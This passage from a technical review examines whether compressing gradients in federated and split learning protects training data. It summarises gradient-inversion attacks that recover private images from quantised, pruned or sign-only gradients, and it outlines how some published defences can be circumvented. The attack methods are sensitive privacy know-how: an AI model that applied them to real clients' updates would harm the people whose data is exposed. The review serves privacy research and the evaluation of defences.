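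ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are collections of labelled photographs, and perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

Gradient compression at 4 bits and above loses almost no accuracy if the buckets, the groups of gradient entries quantised together, are small. 4-bit QSGD lost 0.68 points of accuracy on AlexNet, an older image classifier, with 8,192 entries per bucket instead of 512. Alistarh and colleagues also found that convolutional layers were more sensitive than other layers to 2-bit gradients.

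Without error feedback, the accuracy lost by using one-bit gradients depends heavily on batch size. The scaled sign lost 2.21 points with batches of 128, 3.04 with batches of 32, and 36.35 with batches of 8, where training became extremely unstable. With error feedback, it lost less than one point at all three batch sizes. These experiments used a single worker, so they do not show what happens when clients have different data. *Sign compression for Muon* (2026) tested signs with Muon, a newer training algorithm, and found that the final accuracies of three variants of error feedback were within 0.27 points of one another. It also calls the usual claim of 32-fold compression an idealisation, because some of the traffic still travels at full precision. Karimireddy and colleagues put their own saving at about 64-fold, but their formula of one bit per parameter plus 32 bits per layer gives about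 32-fold. Where clients already use 16-bit numbers, as is common for large models, the limit is 16-fold.

Recent language-model work has generally needed at least about 3 bits per activation. After 600 steps, TAH-QUANT's training loss was 2.49 with 4 bits throughout, 2.58 with 3 bits throughout, and 3.15 when 80% of the groups had only 2 bits. Its default mixture uses 4.41 bits per activation, including 0.61 for scales and other bookkeeping. Wang, Yuan and colleagues reached 2 bits with AQ-SGD, while direct quantisation at such low precision diverged or gave much worse models, some of them worse than a model with no fine-tuning.

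One-bit activations have mostly been tested on small image classifiers. *A Review of Recent Advances of Binary Neural Networks for Edge Computing* (2020) lists an error of 9.90% for a network with binary weights and 10.15% for one with binary weights and activations, a difference of only 0.25 percentage points. Both approaches did poorly on larger datasets. Pham and colleagues, who binarise only the client's layers and leave the server's at full precision, also report only a small loss of accuracy. The choice of gradient estimator can affect accuracy more than the binarisation itself. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) reports accuracy below about 93% with the plain straight-through estimator in the hidden layer and above 98% with another estimator.

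The gradients that the server returns at the cut layer need more precision than the activations. *TAH-QUANT* reports that plain 4-bit quantisation of these gradients made training diverge, with the loss rising from 2.87 to 6.04 in 600 steps, although its own 4-bit method remained stable. Even at 8 bits, training failed once, about 1.9 billion tokens into a long run, and the problem disappeared at 10 bits. The need for precise gradients limits the bandwidth saved by binarising activations. If the client uploads 1 bit per activation and the server returns a 32-bit gradient, the round trip falls from 64 bits to 33, slightly less than a twofold saving. The full 32-fold saving applies only to the upload and to predictions after training.

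Even moderate compression can speed up training a lot on a slow connection. At 100 megabits per second, *TAH-QUANT* processed 4,045 tokens per second while training GPT2-XL, compared with 751 without compression. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the constant exchange of activations and gradients as a severe bottleneck when clients fine-tune large language models with a server's help. The exchange doubles in the U-shaped variant, where the client keeps both the first and last layers so that it never has to send its labels.

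## Why did compressed gradients seem safe?

The idea that compression protects privacy dates from the first gradient-matching paper. In 2019, after recovering photographs and sentences from gradients, Zhu and colleagues degraded the gradients in several ways and repeated their attack. They judged each defence by whether a person could still recognise what the attack recovered, and measured how much accuracy the model lost on CIFAR-100, where it reached 76.3% undefended.

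Half precision, which uses 16 bits per number instead of 32, kept accuracy at 76.1% but did not stop the attack. A 16-bit floating-point number stores every entry, large or small, with an error below 1%, so the attacker lost almost no information. Eight-bit integers did stop the attack, but accuracy fell to 53.7%. Integer levels are evenly spaced, so if one scale covers a whole layer, every entry smaller than about 1/250 of the largest rounds to zero. Gaussian noise did no better. A variance of 10⁻³ cut accuracy to 73.3% without stopping the attack, while a variance of 10⁻² stopped the attack but cut accuracy to 45.3%.

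The 8-bit accuracy loss was probably due more to that quantiser than to the use of 8 bits, since Alistarh and colleagues lost only about a quarter of a point on ImageNet with 8-bit gradients. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether a quantiser that preserves accuracy also stops the attack.

Pruning looked like the best defence. Zhu and colleagues set between 1% and 70% of the gradient entries to zero, smallest first. Zeroing up to 10% had almost no effect on the attack, 20% left obvious artefacts in the recovered images, and anything beyond that made them unrecognisable. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of a model trained this way, but cited earlier work that had compressed gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy, which means zeroing over 99% of the entries. The attack worked only up to about 20%, so the safety margin looked very large.

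However, the evidence for accuracy and the evidence for privacy come from different systems. The 300-fold figure depends on error feedback, which sends the withheld entries later, but the privacy test used a single gradient whose small entries were permanently discarded. The late entries arrive mixed with the gradients of other batches, so they may not be easy for a server to use.

Some researchers doubted compression early on. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020), in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, rated defences against the attacks then known. They gave gradient compression their lowest mark against Zhu and colleagues' attack, meaning it was wholly ineffective or easy to circumvent. They rated sending only a subset of the gradients as having limited effectiveness. They based these ratings on existing literature, not new experiments.

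### Pruning against a stronger attack

The 20% threshold came from a fragile attack that matched gradients by squared distance. On a trained ResNet, this did much worse than matching them by cosine, even without pruning. Pruning also changes a gradient's direction less than you might expect from the number of zeros, because the smallest entries contribute little to it. Zeroing half of the example vector from the last section turns (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, −0.05) into (0.6, −0.3, 0, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.99.

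In 2021, Huang, Gupta and colleagues repeated the pruning test with the cosine attack in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked 50 images with 10,000 search steps, and gave the attacker the private labels and the private batch-normalisation statistics. They also combined pruning with InstaHide, which blends each training image with others (three in this experiment) and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixels. The network trains on the blended images, so even a perfect gradient inversion recovers only a blend.

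| Defence | Test accuracy | Average LPIPS, batch of 1 | Best-recovered image, batch of 1 | Average LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37% | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 70% pruned | 93.01% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 90% pruned | 90.57% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 99% pruned | 88.61% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% pruned | 83.58% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| InstaHide | 90.04% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
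| InstaHide and 90% pruned | 86.10% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The attack worked almost as well with 70% of the gradient entries pruned as with none pruned, and the reconstructed pictures were still recognisable at 90%. Huang and colleagues concluded that pruning might have to reach 99.9% to defeat this attack, which would reduce accuracy by about 10 points. Combining InstaHide with 90% pruning made batches of 32 pictures almost unrecognisable and reduced accuracy by about 7 points.

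They also estimated how much computing time the attacks needed. Recovering an image took about 15 minutes on one GPU, with or without pruning. With InstaHide, the best available attack had to recover the client's whole dataset first, which they estimated would take about 934 GPU-hours for 5,000 images and 493 GPU-years for 500,000. The InstaHide estimates are for one decoding method, and a better method would lower them.

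Huang and colleagues retuned the attack's smoothness penalty for each defence, but even this test favoured pruning, because the attack still compared every entry of the gradient, including those the client had zeroed.

Later papers have kept reporting lower thresholds for safe pruning. Ovi, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Quantization Enabled Federated Learning to Tackle Gradient Inversion Attacks*, found that 30% pruning was enough for CIFAR-10, while clothing pictures needed 60% and handwritten digits more than 70%, because simple images on a clean background are easier to recover. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack that recovers records after a federated model has supposedly forgotten them. On CIFAR-10 the attack recovered nothing important once pruning exceeded 60%, but accuracy fell from 78.32% at 50% pruning to 62.21% at 80%. The reported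 safe level of pruning for CIFAR-10 therefore ranges from 30% to 99.9%, depending largely on the attacker.

### An outline of a dog

Random projection also shortens the gradient. *Intrinisic Gradient Compression for Federated Learning* (Melas-Kyriazi and Wang, 2021) has each client multiply its gradient $g$, which has $D$ entries, by the transpose of a random matrix $A$ and send only the resulting $d$ numbers, $A^\top g$. The server multiplies these by $A$ to get the estimate $AA^\top g$, which is correct on average. Both sides generate $A$ from a shared random seed, so the matrix doesn't have to be sent.

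Melas-Kyriazi and Wang tested privacy on one random ImageNet picture, of a dog, using a ResNet-152 with about 60 million parameters. They compressed the gradient about 900-fold, to 65,536 numbers. After 24,000 iterations, reconstruction from the full gradient gave a fairly good copy of the picture. Reconstruction from the compressed gradient gave a much poorer one, but the dog's outline was still visible. They said that solving the problem entirely would take something like differential privacy.

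One picture is weak evidence, and there is reason to think that the attack could have done better. At 32 bits each, the 65,536 numbers take up about 2.1 million bits, more than the 1.2 million in a raw colour image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Random projection also roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so an attacker who multiplies the gradient of its own guess by the same $A^\top$ can estimate the cosine between the two full gradients with a typical error of around 0.005. The server has $A$ because it needs the matrix to decompress. Melas-Kyriazi and Wang's description of the experiment doesn't mention this comparison.

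They did not report how much accuracy the ResNet-152 loses under this compression. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, with the same 65,536 numbers, perplexity rose from 13.9 to 20.6.

### Mixed quantisation and its secret ranges

Ovi and colleagues claimed that their 2023 quantisation scheme reduces the attacker's success rate to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. The scheme relies on withholding from the server the numbers needed to undo the quantisation.

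1. Each client computes a gradient for every layer, as in ordinary federated learning.
2. For each layer, the client finds the smallest and largest gradient values and chooses a width of 8 or 16 bits, a "mode" and a rounding rule. The mode is the formula that turns the range into a scale.
3. The client multiplies the layer's gradient by the scale, rounds it, and sends the integers. It keeps the range, mode and rounding rule to itself.
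4. The server averages the integers, giving more weight to clients with more data, and updates a quantised copy of the model without converting anything back.
5. The clients download the result, turn it back into ordinary numbers using the ranges they kept, and train again.

Suppose the example vector is a layer's whole gradient and the client uses a symmetric 8-bit mode. The largest magnitude is 0.6, so the scale is 127/0.6, about 212, and the server receives (127, −64, 21, −11). Ovi and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know the range is very unlikely to recover the data. An attacker who guesses the modes would face $m^L$ combinations for $m$ modes and $L$ layers.

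In the experiments, 15 simulated clients trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Quantising the gradients lowered accuracy from 97.05% to 96.67% on handwritten digits (MNIST), from 86.8% to 85.22% on clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), and from 60.04% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. Enough Gaussian noise to stop the attacks would have lowered it by 11 to 18 points. Existing attacks, most of which search for images whose gradients match the shared ones, were then run for up to 500 iterations. They recovered images within 40 iterations from ordinary gradients and recovered nothing from quantised ones. PSNR, which measures how closely a recovered image matches the original, dropped from 23.3 dB to 7.9 dB for the attack of Geiping and colleagues, and from 55.3 dB to 8.2 dB for that of Zhu and colleagues.

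### What a secret scale conceals

All these attacks predate the defence and were designed for real-valued gradients, and Ovi and colleagues did not adapt any of them to quantisation. Given the raw integers, an attack that measures squared distance searches for an image whose gradient contains 127 where the true value is 0.6. Cosine matching over the whole gradient also has problems, because 16-bit integers can be about 258 times as large as 8-bit ones, so the 16-bit layers dominate the comparison. The reconstructions score about 8 dB, which is worse than a blank grey rectangle would score for a typical photograph. Such poor results suggest that the search failed, which is weak evidence that the image cannot be recovered from the integers.

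Ovi and colleagues' ablation supports the same conclusion. When they converted the integers back in the correct mode before attacking, they recovered the image with negligible background noise. Rounding to 8 and 16 bits had therefore removed almost no information about the image, and all the protection came from keeping the ranges and modes secret.

That secrecy protects very little. Up to rounding, the server receives for layer $l$

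$$q_l = s_l\, g_l + o_l ,$$

where $g_l$ is the true gradient, $s_l$ is the secret positive scale and $o_l$ is a secret offset, the same for every entry in the layer. The attacker can compare $q_l$ with the gradient $g'_l$ of its own guess by correlation, which subtracts each vector's mean before taking the cosine:

$$\mathrm{corr}(q_l, g'_l) = \frac{\langle q_l - \bar q_l,\; g'_l - \bar g'_l\rangle}{\|q_l - \bar q_l\|\,\|g'_l - \bar g'_l\|} .$$

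Subtracting the mean removes $o_l$, and $s_l$ cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The correlation is therefore the same as with the true gradient. The attacker searches for the image that maximises the sum of the correlations over the layers, without needing to know a range or a mode.

If an offset mode maps the example vector's range, −0.3 to 0.6, onto −128 to 127, the server receives (127, −128, −15, −57). The cosine similarity between these integers and the true gradient is only 0.90, but their correlation is above 0.9999.

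The modes are probably those of TensorFlow, the software library that Ovi and colleagues used, because their description of the "mode" setting closely follows its documentation. TensorFlow has three modes, each of which scales and rounds values, with at most an added offset. Its two rounding rules differ only when a value falls exactly halfway between two integers. With three modes and LeNet-5's five layers of weights, $m^L$ is 243, so an attacker with no better method could use a computer to try every combination.

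Only the magnitude and mean of each layer's gradient stay secret. These are ten numbers, or twenty if the client quantises weights and biases separately, compared with roughly 44,000 in the full gradient. The layers' relative magnitudes help somewhat with gradient matching, so an attacker without them may do slightly worse. Running the per-layer attack would show how much difference keeping these numbers secret makes, but Ovi and colleagues did not run it.

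### How can the server average numbers it cannot read?

Withholding the ranges also creates a problem for training. Suppose two clients send the gradient of the same weight. The first client's gradient is 0.1, which is the largest magnitude in its layer, so it sends 127. The second client's gradient is −1 and the largest magnitude in its layer is 2, so it sends −64. The integers average to 31.5, while the true average is −0.45, so the server would move the weight in the wrong direction.

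In *THC*, a system for speeding up training in data centres, Li, Ben Basat and colleagues (2023) worked out when a server can average quantised gradients directly, without wasting time converting every message back to full precision. With evenly spaced levels, this works if all the workers use the same range and number of bits. Each round of THC therefore begins with every worker sending the server its smallest and largest gradient values, and the server returning the overall minimum and maximum. If the ranges differ, the server has to convert each message separately, and for that it needs each worker's range. Either way, the server learns the ranges that mixed quantisation withholds. Li and colleagues knew of one earlier compressor that avoids the problem, signSGD, where the server only counts votes.

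The accuracy reported for the defence in 2023 may have come from an earlier version. In *Leveraging Mixed Precision Quantization to Tackle Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), Ovi, Roy and colleagues had the server convert the gradients back to ordinary numbers before averaging them, which requires the scales. The 2023 paper drops this step and presents its absence as a privacy benefit, yet the accuracies in the two papers are identical to the last digit on all three datasets. The simplest explanation is that the figures come from the earlier system, where the scales are not hidden from an honest-but-curious server.

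Clients could instead agree on one range and keep it from the server. The averaging would then work, but the range would be a shared key, and a server that controlled a single client would have it. Ovi and colleagues reject homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers, partly because it requires clients to share keys.

### An attack built for exact gradients

All these experiments rest on the assumption that an attack built for exact gradients measures how much a compressed gradient leaks. With an exact gradient, the private image has a mismatch of zero, so no other image can have a lower one. Compression removes that guarantee. If a client sends only the largest entry of the example vector, the cosine between the true gradient and the message is 0.88, so the private image has a mismatch of 0.12. The search may then settle on another image with a lower mismatch. A failed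 attack can mean that the information is gone, or only that the attacker compared a compressed vector with an uncompressed one.

An attacker can remove this ambiguity by compressing the gradient of its guess in the same way before comparing. The private image then matches perfectly again if the compressor uses no unknown randomness. This is easy for pruning, because the zeros in the message show which entries the client dropped. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes an attacker that zeroes the same entries in its own gradient.

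## What can an attacker recover from compressed gradients?

A compressed gradient rules out fewer images than an exact one. Even if an attacker compresses the gradient of its guess before comparing the two, a search that can change every pixel freely may settle on noise that matches almost as well as the private image. Attackers have got round this by using knowledge of what images look like. Some restrict the search to plausible pictures, and others train a network on examples to turn a compressed gradient directly into a picture.

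### Searching among small images

In 2022, Yue and colleagues attacked a more realistic client than most earlier work did. The client trained on a batch of 16 ImageNet photographs, at 128 by 128 pixels, for five local epochs, and uploaded the total change in its weights. The server was honest but curious and knew the labels, which Yue and colleagues assumed it could work out from the update. In this setting the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues failed even on uncompressed updates, so a failure on compressed ones could not be attributed to compression.

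Their attack has four steps.

1. The server starts from random noise and shrinks it by a factor of four in each direction. This leaves 3,072 unknown values per image instead of 49,152.
2. It enlarges the small image to full size with bicubic interpolation, which draws smooth curves between neighbouring pixels, and computes the update that a client with this image would have sent.
3. It adjusts the small image to reduce the squared distance between that update and the real one, and repeats steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
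4. It runs the enlarged result through a network that sharpens degraded pictures. Yue and colleagues trained this network on ImageNet photographs that they had shrunk, blurred and covered in noise, so that it learned to restore the originals.

Neither half of the attack works well alone. Without the sharpening network, the pictures were blurred and distorted, with some structure visible. Without the small image, they were unrecognisable even after 20,000 iterations and sharpening. Together, the two halves reduced LPIPS, the perceptual distance between reconstruction and original, from 0.7 to 0.2.

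Yue and colleagues then compressed the updates in three ways: uniform quantisation to 3 bits, QSGD at 3 bits, and top-$k$ with 95% of the entries set to zero. In all three cases the reconstructions looked similar to the private photographs. They support this with pictures rather than a table of scores, and for most tests they show four random images from a batch. Quality varied within a batch. In a test with 128 images, the best reconstructions clearly showed what the photographs contained, while the worst were almost unrecognisable.

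One-bit updates needed a different objective. The sign function is flat, so a search that applied it to the guess's gradient would have no slope to follow. Yue and colleagues replaced it with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1:

$$\min_{z}\;\big\|\tanh(g'(z)) - \mathrm{sign}(g)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $z$ is the small image, $g'(z)$ is the update that it would produce and $g$ is the client's update.

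The hyperbolic tangent is a rough substitute for the sign. For the example vector (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, −0.05), the client sends (1, −1, 1, −1), but the hyperbolic tangents are (0.54, −0.29, 0.10, −0.05), so even the private image has a mismatch of 2.4. A guess with a gradient ten times larger in the same direction would have a mismatch of only 0.35. The objective therefore favours large gradients as well as correct signs, and it does little to determine an image's overall brightness and contrast.

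The reconstructions had reduced contrast, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the loss of magnitudes. They corrected it with histogram equalisation, a standard method that spreads an image's brightness values over the full range. The corrected images showed the main object in each photograph and the layout of the background. Their average structural similarity to the originals (SSIM, where 1 means identical) was only 0.37, but Yue and colleagues argue that this understates the leak because shifted colours lower the score.

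The attacker in these experiments had auxiliary data that matched the private images in subject and style. The sharpening network was trained on ImageNet's training photographs, and the private images came from ImageNet's validation set. Yue and colleagues did not test the attack without such a match.

### Learning the inverse from examples

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, did away with the search. Their attack applies the decoder idea from feature inversion to gradients. The server takes auxiliary images, computes the gradient that a client would obtain from each one, compresses it as the client does, and trains a network $h$ to return the image:

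$$\min_h \sum_u \Big\| h\big(\mathcal C(\nabla_W\, \ell(F(u,W),y_u))\big) - u \Big\|^2 .$$

Here $u$ is an auxiliary image with label $y_u$, $F$ is the shared model with weights $W$, and $\mathcal C$ is the compressor. The attack is adaptive without any special design. If clients switch from signs to pruning, the server generates new training pairs and retrains, without having to differentiate through the compressor or devise a smooth substitute for it.

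Wu and colleagues tested two image classifiers, a LeNet with about 15,000 parameters and a ResNet20 with about 270,000. The auxiliary data were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the private data came from its test set. The network that inverted the gradients had three fully connected layers and took about an hour and a half to train on one GPU. The ResNet20 gradient was too long for this network, so they first assigned its entries to random bins and added up each bin, which halved the length.

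They compared their attack with two searches, the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues and GI-GIP, which searches through an image generator trained on similar data. They adapted both to the compression. For pruned gradients, the searches compared only the entries the client had kept. For signs, the searches penalised entries where the guess's gradient had the wrong sign. The table gives the mean squared error over 1,000 test images when the server attacks the gradient of a single image.

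| Network | Attack | No compression | Signs | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Cosine search | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| LeNet | Generator search | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 |
| LeNet | Wu and colleagues | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| ResNet20 | Cosine search | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.171 |
| ResNet20 | Generator search | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.238 |
| ResNet20 | Wu and colleagues | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

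An attacker that ignored the gradient and always guessed the average colour would have an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10, which is the variance of its pixel values. Both searches did worse than this on LeNet's signs. Wu and colleagues' error was 0.014, about a quarter of the average-colour error. Their reconstructions were clearly worse than those from uncompressed gradients, with an SSIM of 0.60 against 0.85, but the object is still recognisable in all four sample pictures they show. With 99% pruning, the error was about half that of the average-colour guess.

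The figures of 0.116 and 0.091 may not be the best a search can do with signs. The adapted objective is zero when no sign is wrong, but it is also nearly zero for any guess with a tiny gradient, such as an image the model already classifies very confidently, so a search can stop there without having matched anything. When Wu and colleagues attacked four images at once, they used the hyperbolic tangent instead, and the two searches still had errors of 0.265 and 0.082 on LeNet's signs. A better objective may not be enough for a search over unrestricted pixels.

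With four images, the learned attack's error on LeNet rose to 0.023 for signs and 0.031 for pruning. On ResNet20 it was between 0.035 and 0.038 with or without compression. Each of the four clients compressed the gradient of one image, and the server received the sum. Each entry of a sum of four signs can take five values, so the server learns more from it than from the signs of one averaged gradient. Wu and colleagues did not test larger batches.

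Few real attackers would have 50,000 auxiliary images from exactly the right collection, but the LeNet attack did almost as well with 5,000 images as with all 50,000. Even with 500, its error was below that of both searches when clients compressed their gradients.

Wu and colleagues also tested mismatched data by splitting CIFAR-10's ten classes in half. The private images came from one half, and the auxiliary images came mostly or entirely from the other. When 250 of the 25,000 auxiliary images (1%) came from the same half as the private images, the error in reconstructing images from gradient signs was at most 0.02. When none did, the error was very high.

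As a partial remedy, they converted the mismatched images into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and measured the mean and variance of each frequency. They then drew random values with the same means and variances, converted them into artificial images, and added these to the training set. The error was 0.015 without compression, 0.036 with signs and 0.045 with 99% pruning. The last figure is slightly worse than the generator search achieved with the advantage of matching data. The mismatched images were still small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, so the test is weak evidence about an attacker whose data are of an entirely different kind.

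The inverting network works for one set of weights $W$. A federated server sends out new weights each round, so it would have to train a new network for every round it wanted to attack. It could do this later, since it can store a client's message and the weights that produced it. Wu and colleagues also used this method to invert compressed gradients of text.

### Attacks on heavily pruned gradients

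Pruning can go much further than 99%, and two attacks target these extreme cases. HCGLA, from December 2022, is a search that starts from a specially prepared image instead of random noise, to make up for some of the information that compression removes. It optimises the image, cleans it with a denoising network trained for the purpose, and optimises it again. It worked on gradients compressed to 0.1%, while the best earlier attacks needed about 70%, hence its claimed 700-fold improvement.

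A gradient compressed to 0.1% of its entries can still contain more numbers than the image it was computed from. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, so 0.1% of its gradient would be about 11,700 numbers, nearly four times the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The positions of those numbers also contain information, because they show which parameters the image affected most.

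The other attack, FGLA, takes milliseconds. *Fast Generation-Based Gradient Leakage Attacks against Highly Compressed Gradients* describes it as a division followed by a generator. The division applies to the classifier's last fully connected layer, which has one neuron per class. Suppose a batch of $B$ images contains one image with label $y$. The weight gradient of neuron $y$ consists mostly of that image's features, the activations that enter the last layer, plus small contributions from the other images. FGLA estimates those contributions from the neurons of classes that do not occur in the batch, and subtracts them before dividing:

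$$\text{features of image } y \;\approx\; \frac{\partial \ell/\partial W_y - \bar w}{\partial \ell/\partial b_y - \bar b},$$

where $\bar w$ and $\bar b$ are the average weight and bias gradients of the absent classes, multiplied by $(B-1)/B$. A generator that the attacker has trained in advance on auxiliary images then turns the features into a picture. Nearly all the work happens before the client sends anything.

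Pruning has little effect on the division. The surviving entries are exact, so the attacker obtains approximately correct features at those positions and zeros elsewhere, provided that the bias gradient of neuron $y$ also survives. If two images have the same label, the attacker recovers a mixture of their features. With signs alone, the division returns 1 for almost every feature, so a one-bit gradient would need a different attack.

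### Filling in what compression removed

A generator can do more than sharpen a blurred result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, restricted the whole search to pictures that a generative adversarial network can produce. Such a network turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a realistic image. The attacker searches for the latent vector $z$ whose image gives the right compressed gradient:

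$$\min_z\; \big\|\, y - \mathcal T\big(\nabla \ell(G(z))\big) \big\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $y$ is the gradient that the client sent, $G$ is the generator, $\mathcal T$ imitates the client's defence, and $R$ keeps the latent vector within the range on which the generator was trained.

The server does not need to know the defence's settings. For pruning, it counts the non-zero entries in each layer of the client's gradient and prunes its own guessed gradient to the same level. It can also read the label from the last layer's gradient because, when that layer's inputs are never negative, only the correct class's neuron has negative weight gradients.

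Li, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of an untrained ResNet-18 on a single image, pruned 90% of it, and tried to reconstruct the image from the rest. On 32-by-32-pixel portraits from the CelebA collection, their attack had an LPIPS of 0.16, while the four earlier attacks they tested were all near 0.8. It recovered the person's gender, hairstyle, hair and skin colour, head position and background colour, but not their exact face. On ImageNet photographs its LPIPS was 0.52, against about 0.9 for the others, and the result usually showed the composition of the original. They did not test quantisation.

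On ImageNet the reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.21, much worse than a blank grey rectangle would usually score, although they looked realistic and resembled the originals. The generator produces plausible details regardless of where the true ones are, and a dog facing the wrong way adds a lot to the pixel error. It also omits things it has not learned to generate. The reconstruction of one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog left out a person who was in the original.

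The generator for ImageNet also receives the label, so a convincing picture might contain no information beyond "Bernese mountain dog". An experiment by Yue and colleagues helps to separate what the reconstructions reveal from what the label supplies. They took reconstructions from their own attack, searched a similar generator for matching images, and used an automatic tagger to describe the results. For four photographs, 58% to 63% of all the tags given to either the original or the generated image were given to both. For random pictures of the right class, the figure was about 25%. The reconstructions therefore revealed more than the class, such as snow behind a mailbox or the position of a butterfly on a flower. The method failed on photographs with several main objects, and on faces it did not reveal who the person was.

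### Passive and malicious servers in 2026

Attacks on uncompressed gradients have improved a great deal since 2022, and two papers from 2026, which give the attacker different powers, also tested such attacks on compressed gradients. *Cracking Federated Privacy*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, assumes an honest-but-curious server, which does not alter the model. The server knows the model, the loss function, and the size and number of the images, but has no auxiliary data or batch-normalisation statistics.

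The search has two stages. The first aligns the direction of the guess's gradient with the client's, using one cosine over all entries and another over only the entries where the client's gradient is nonzero. The second matches the magnitudes while changing the direction as little as possible. On CIFAR-10 images without compression, the attack reached a PSNR of 47.7 dB, close to an exact copy, compared with 25.5 dB for the best earlier attack.

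The first stage is designed for gradients that contain many zeros even before pruning. The share of zeros depends on how the clients' model was initialised, and the attack of Geiping and colleagues did worse as that share rose. The share of zeros correlated with PSNR at −0.68 on portraits and −0.48 on CIFAR-10.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues pruned the gradient of a single portrait at 224 by 224 pixels. PSNR stayed above 21 dB with up to half of the entries removed, fell to about 17 dB at 70%, and was below 14 dB at 90%. The face remained recognisable up to 70%, whereas the threshold was about 20% in the 2019 test by Zhu, Liu and Han. The later attack used no generator or training photographs, so its result at 90% is weak evidence of what an attacker with auxiliary data could recover. Zhu, Yang and colleagues did not test quantisation, and their attack had no advantage over earlier ones at batch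 sizes of 16 or more.

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a more powerful server, which can send clients any weights and biases but cannot change the network's architecture. The server gives all neurons in a fully connected layer the same weights, so they compute the same weighted sum of their inputs, and sets each neuron's bias so that it activates at a different threshold. Each image activates every neuron whose threshold its sum exceeds. If exactly one image's sum falls between two neighbouring thresholds, the gradients of those two neurons differ only by that image's contribution. The server subtracts one gradient from the other and divides as before to recover the activations that the image sent into the layer.

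The attacker still has to turn the activations back into an image. Gong and colleagues give the first convolutional layer random weights and make the later ones pass their inputs on unchanged. They then search for the image that matches the activations and combines the fewest wave patterns, because natural images can be built from only a few. Without compression, the attack recovered batches of 32 ImageNet photographs at an average PSNR of 105 dB, which is essentially exact, compared with 17 dB for an earlier malicious-server attack.

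With gradient quantisation and the same batches of 32, the PSNR of Gong and colleagues' attack was 5 times that of the earlier attack on a convolutional network and 1.35 times on a fully connected one. With pruning, the factors were 3 and 1.12. These ratios are hard to interpret because PSNR is already logarithmic, but the small advantage on fully connected networks suggests that compression removed much of what the new attack adds there. Reconstructions improved as clients sent more bits or kept more entries. This fits the attack's method of subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons, because rounding errors can swamp the small difference between them. One-bit messages from two such neurons would usually be nearly identical, so subtracting them would leave very little.

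Neither 2026 paper tests a passive server on quantised gradients. The 2022 experiments with the hyperbolic tangent and the inverting network are more direct evidence about one-bit gradients, but in both, the attacker had well-matched auxiliary data. Researchers disagree about how realistic the small batches and single steps in many of these tests are.

### How many bits does an image need?

How much a binarised gradient can reveal depends on the number of entries as well as the bits per entry. A raw CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 colour values at 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. ResNet20's gradient has 270,000 signs at one bit each, which is 11 times as many bits as the image. LeNet's has 15,000, about 60% as many as the image, which is too few to encode every possible 32 × 32 picture, but Wu and colleagues still recovered most of the image from them.

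They could do so because the attacker does not have to distinguish between all possible pictures. Nearly all of those look like static, while natural images are far more predictable. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours, edges continue, and the sky tends to be at the top. Generative models can losslessly encode CIFAR-10 images in about 3 bits per colour value, or roughly 9,000 bits per image, well below 15,000.

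An approximate copy needs fewer still. By a standard result in information theory, describing values of variance $\sigma^2$ with a mean squared error of $D$ takes at most

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

bits per value on average, if one encodes many values together. With a variance of 0.06 and the error of 0.014 that Wu and colleagues reached on signs, this comes to about 1.05 bits per value, or 3,200 bits per image. That figure treats every value as independent, so for real images the number is lower. The signs have room for more than four times as much.

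The same calculation explains why 99% pruning leaves an attacker so much information. A client training LeNet still sends 150 gradient entries, which take 6,900 bits at 32 bits for each value and 14 bits for its position. A reconstruction with an error of 0.029 needs at most 1,600 bits.

These counts are upper limits on what a message can contain, and the real content is often much smaller. For example, in the last layer of a classifier whose features are always positive, the signs of a single image's gradient reveal only the label, because each neuron's signs are all the same. Wu and colleagues' reconstruction error was about the same with ResNet20's 270,000 signs (0.013) as with LeNet's 15,000 (0.014).

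Counting bits does show how small a message would have to be before its size alone protected the data. A client that averages gradients over a batch before taking signs sends the same number of bits however many images are in the batch, so LeNet's signs would leave fewer than 1,000 bits per image for a batch of 16. Message size gives less protection in larger models, since the signs of a network with 100 million weights have as many bits as 83 raw photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

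The argument also depends on what the attacker already knows. When Wu and colleagues removed all auxiliary images of the right classes, the error became very high, even though the 15,000 signs were the same. A message too short to describe an arbitrary image may still be long enough to identify one portrait among the plausible ones.

### What compression can and cannot guarantee

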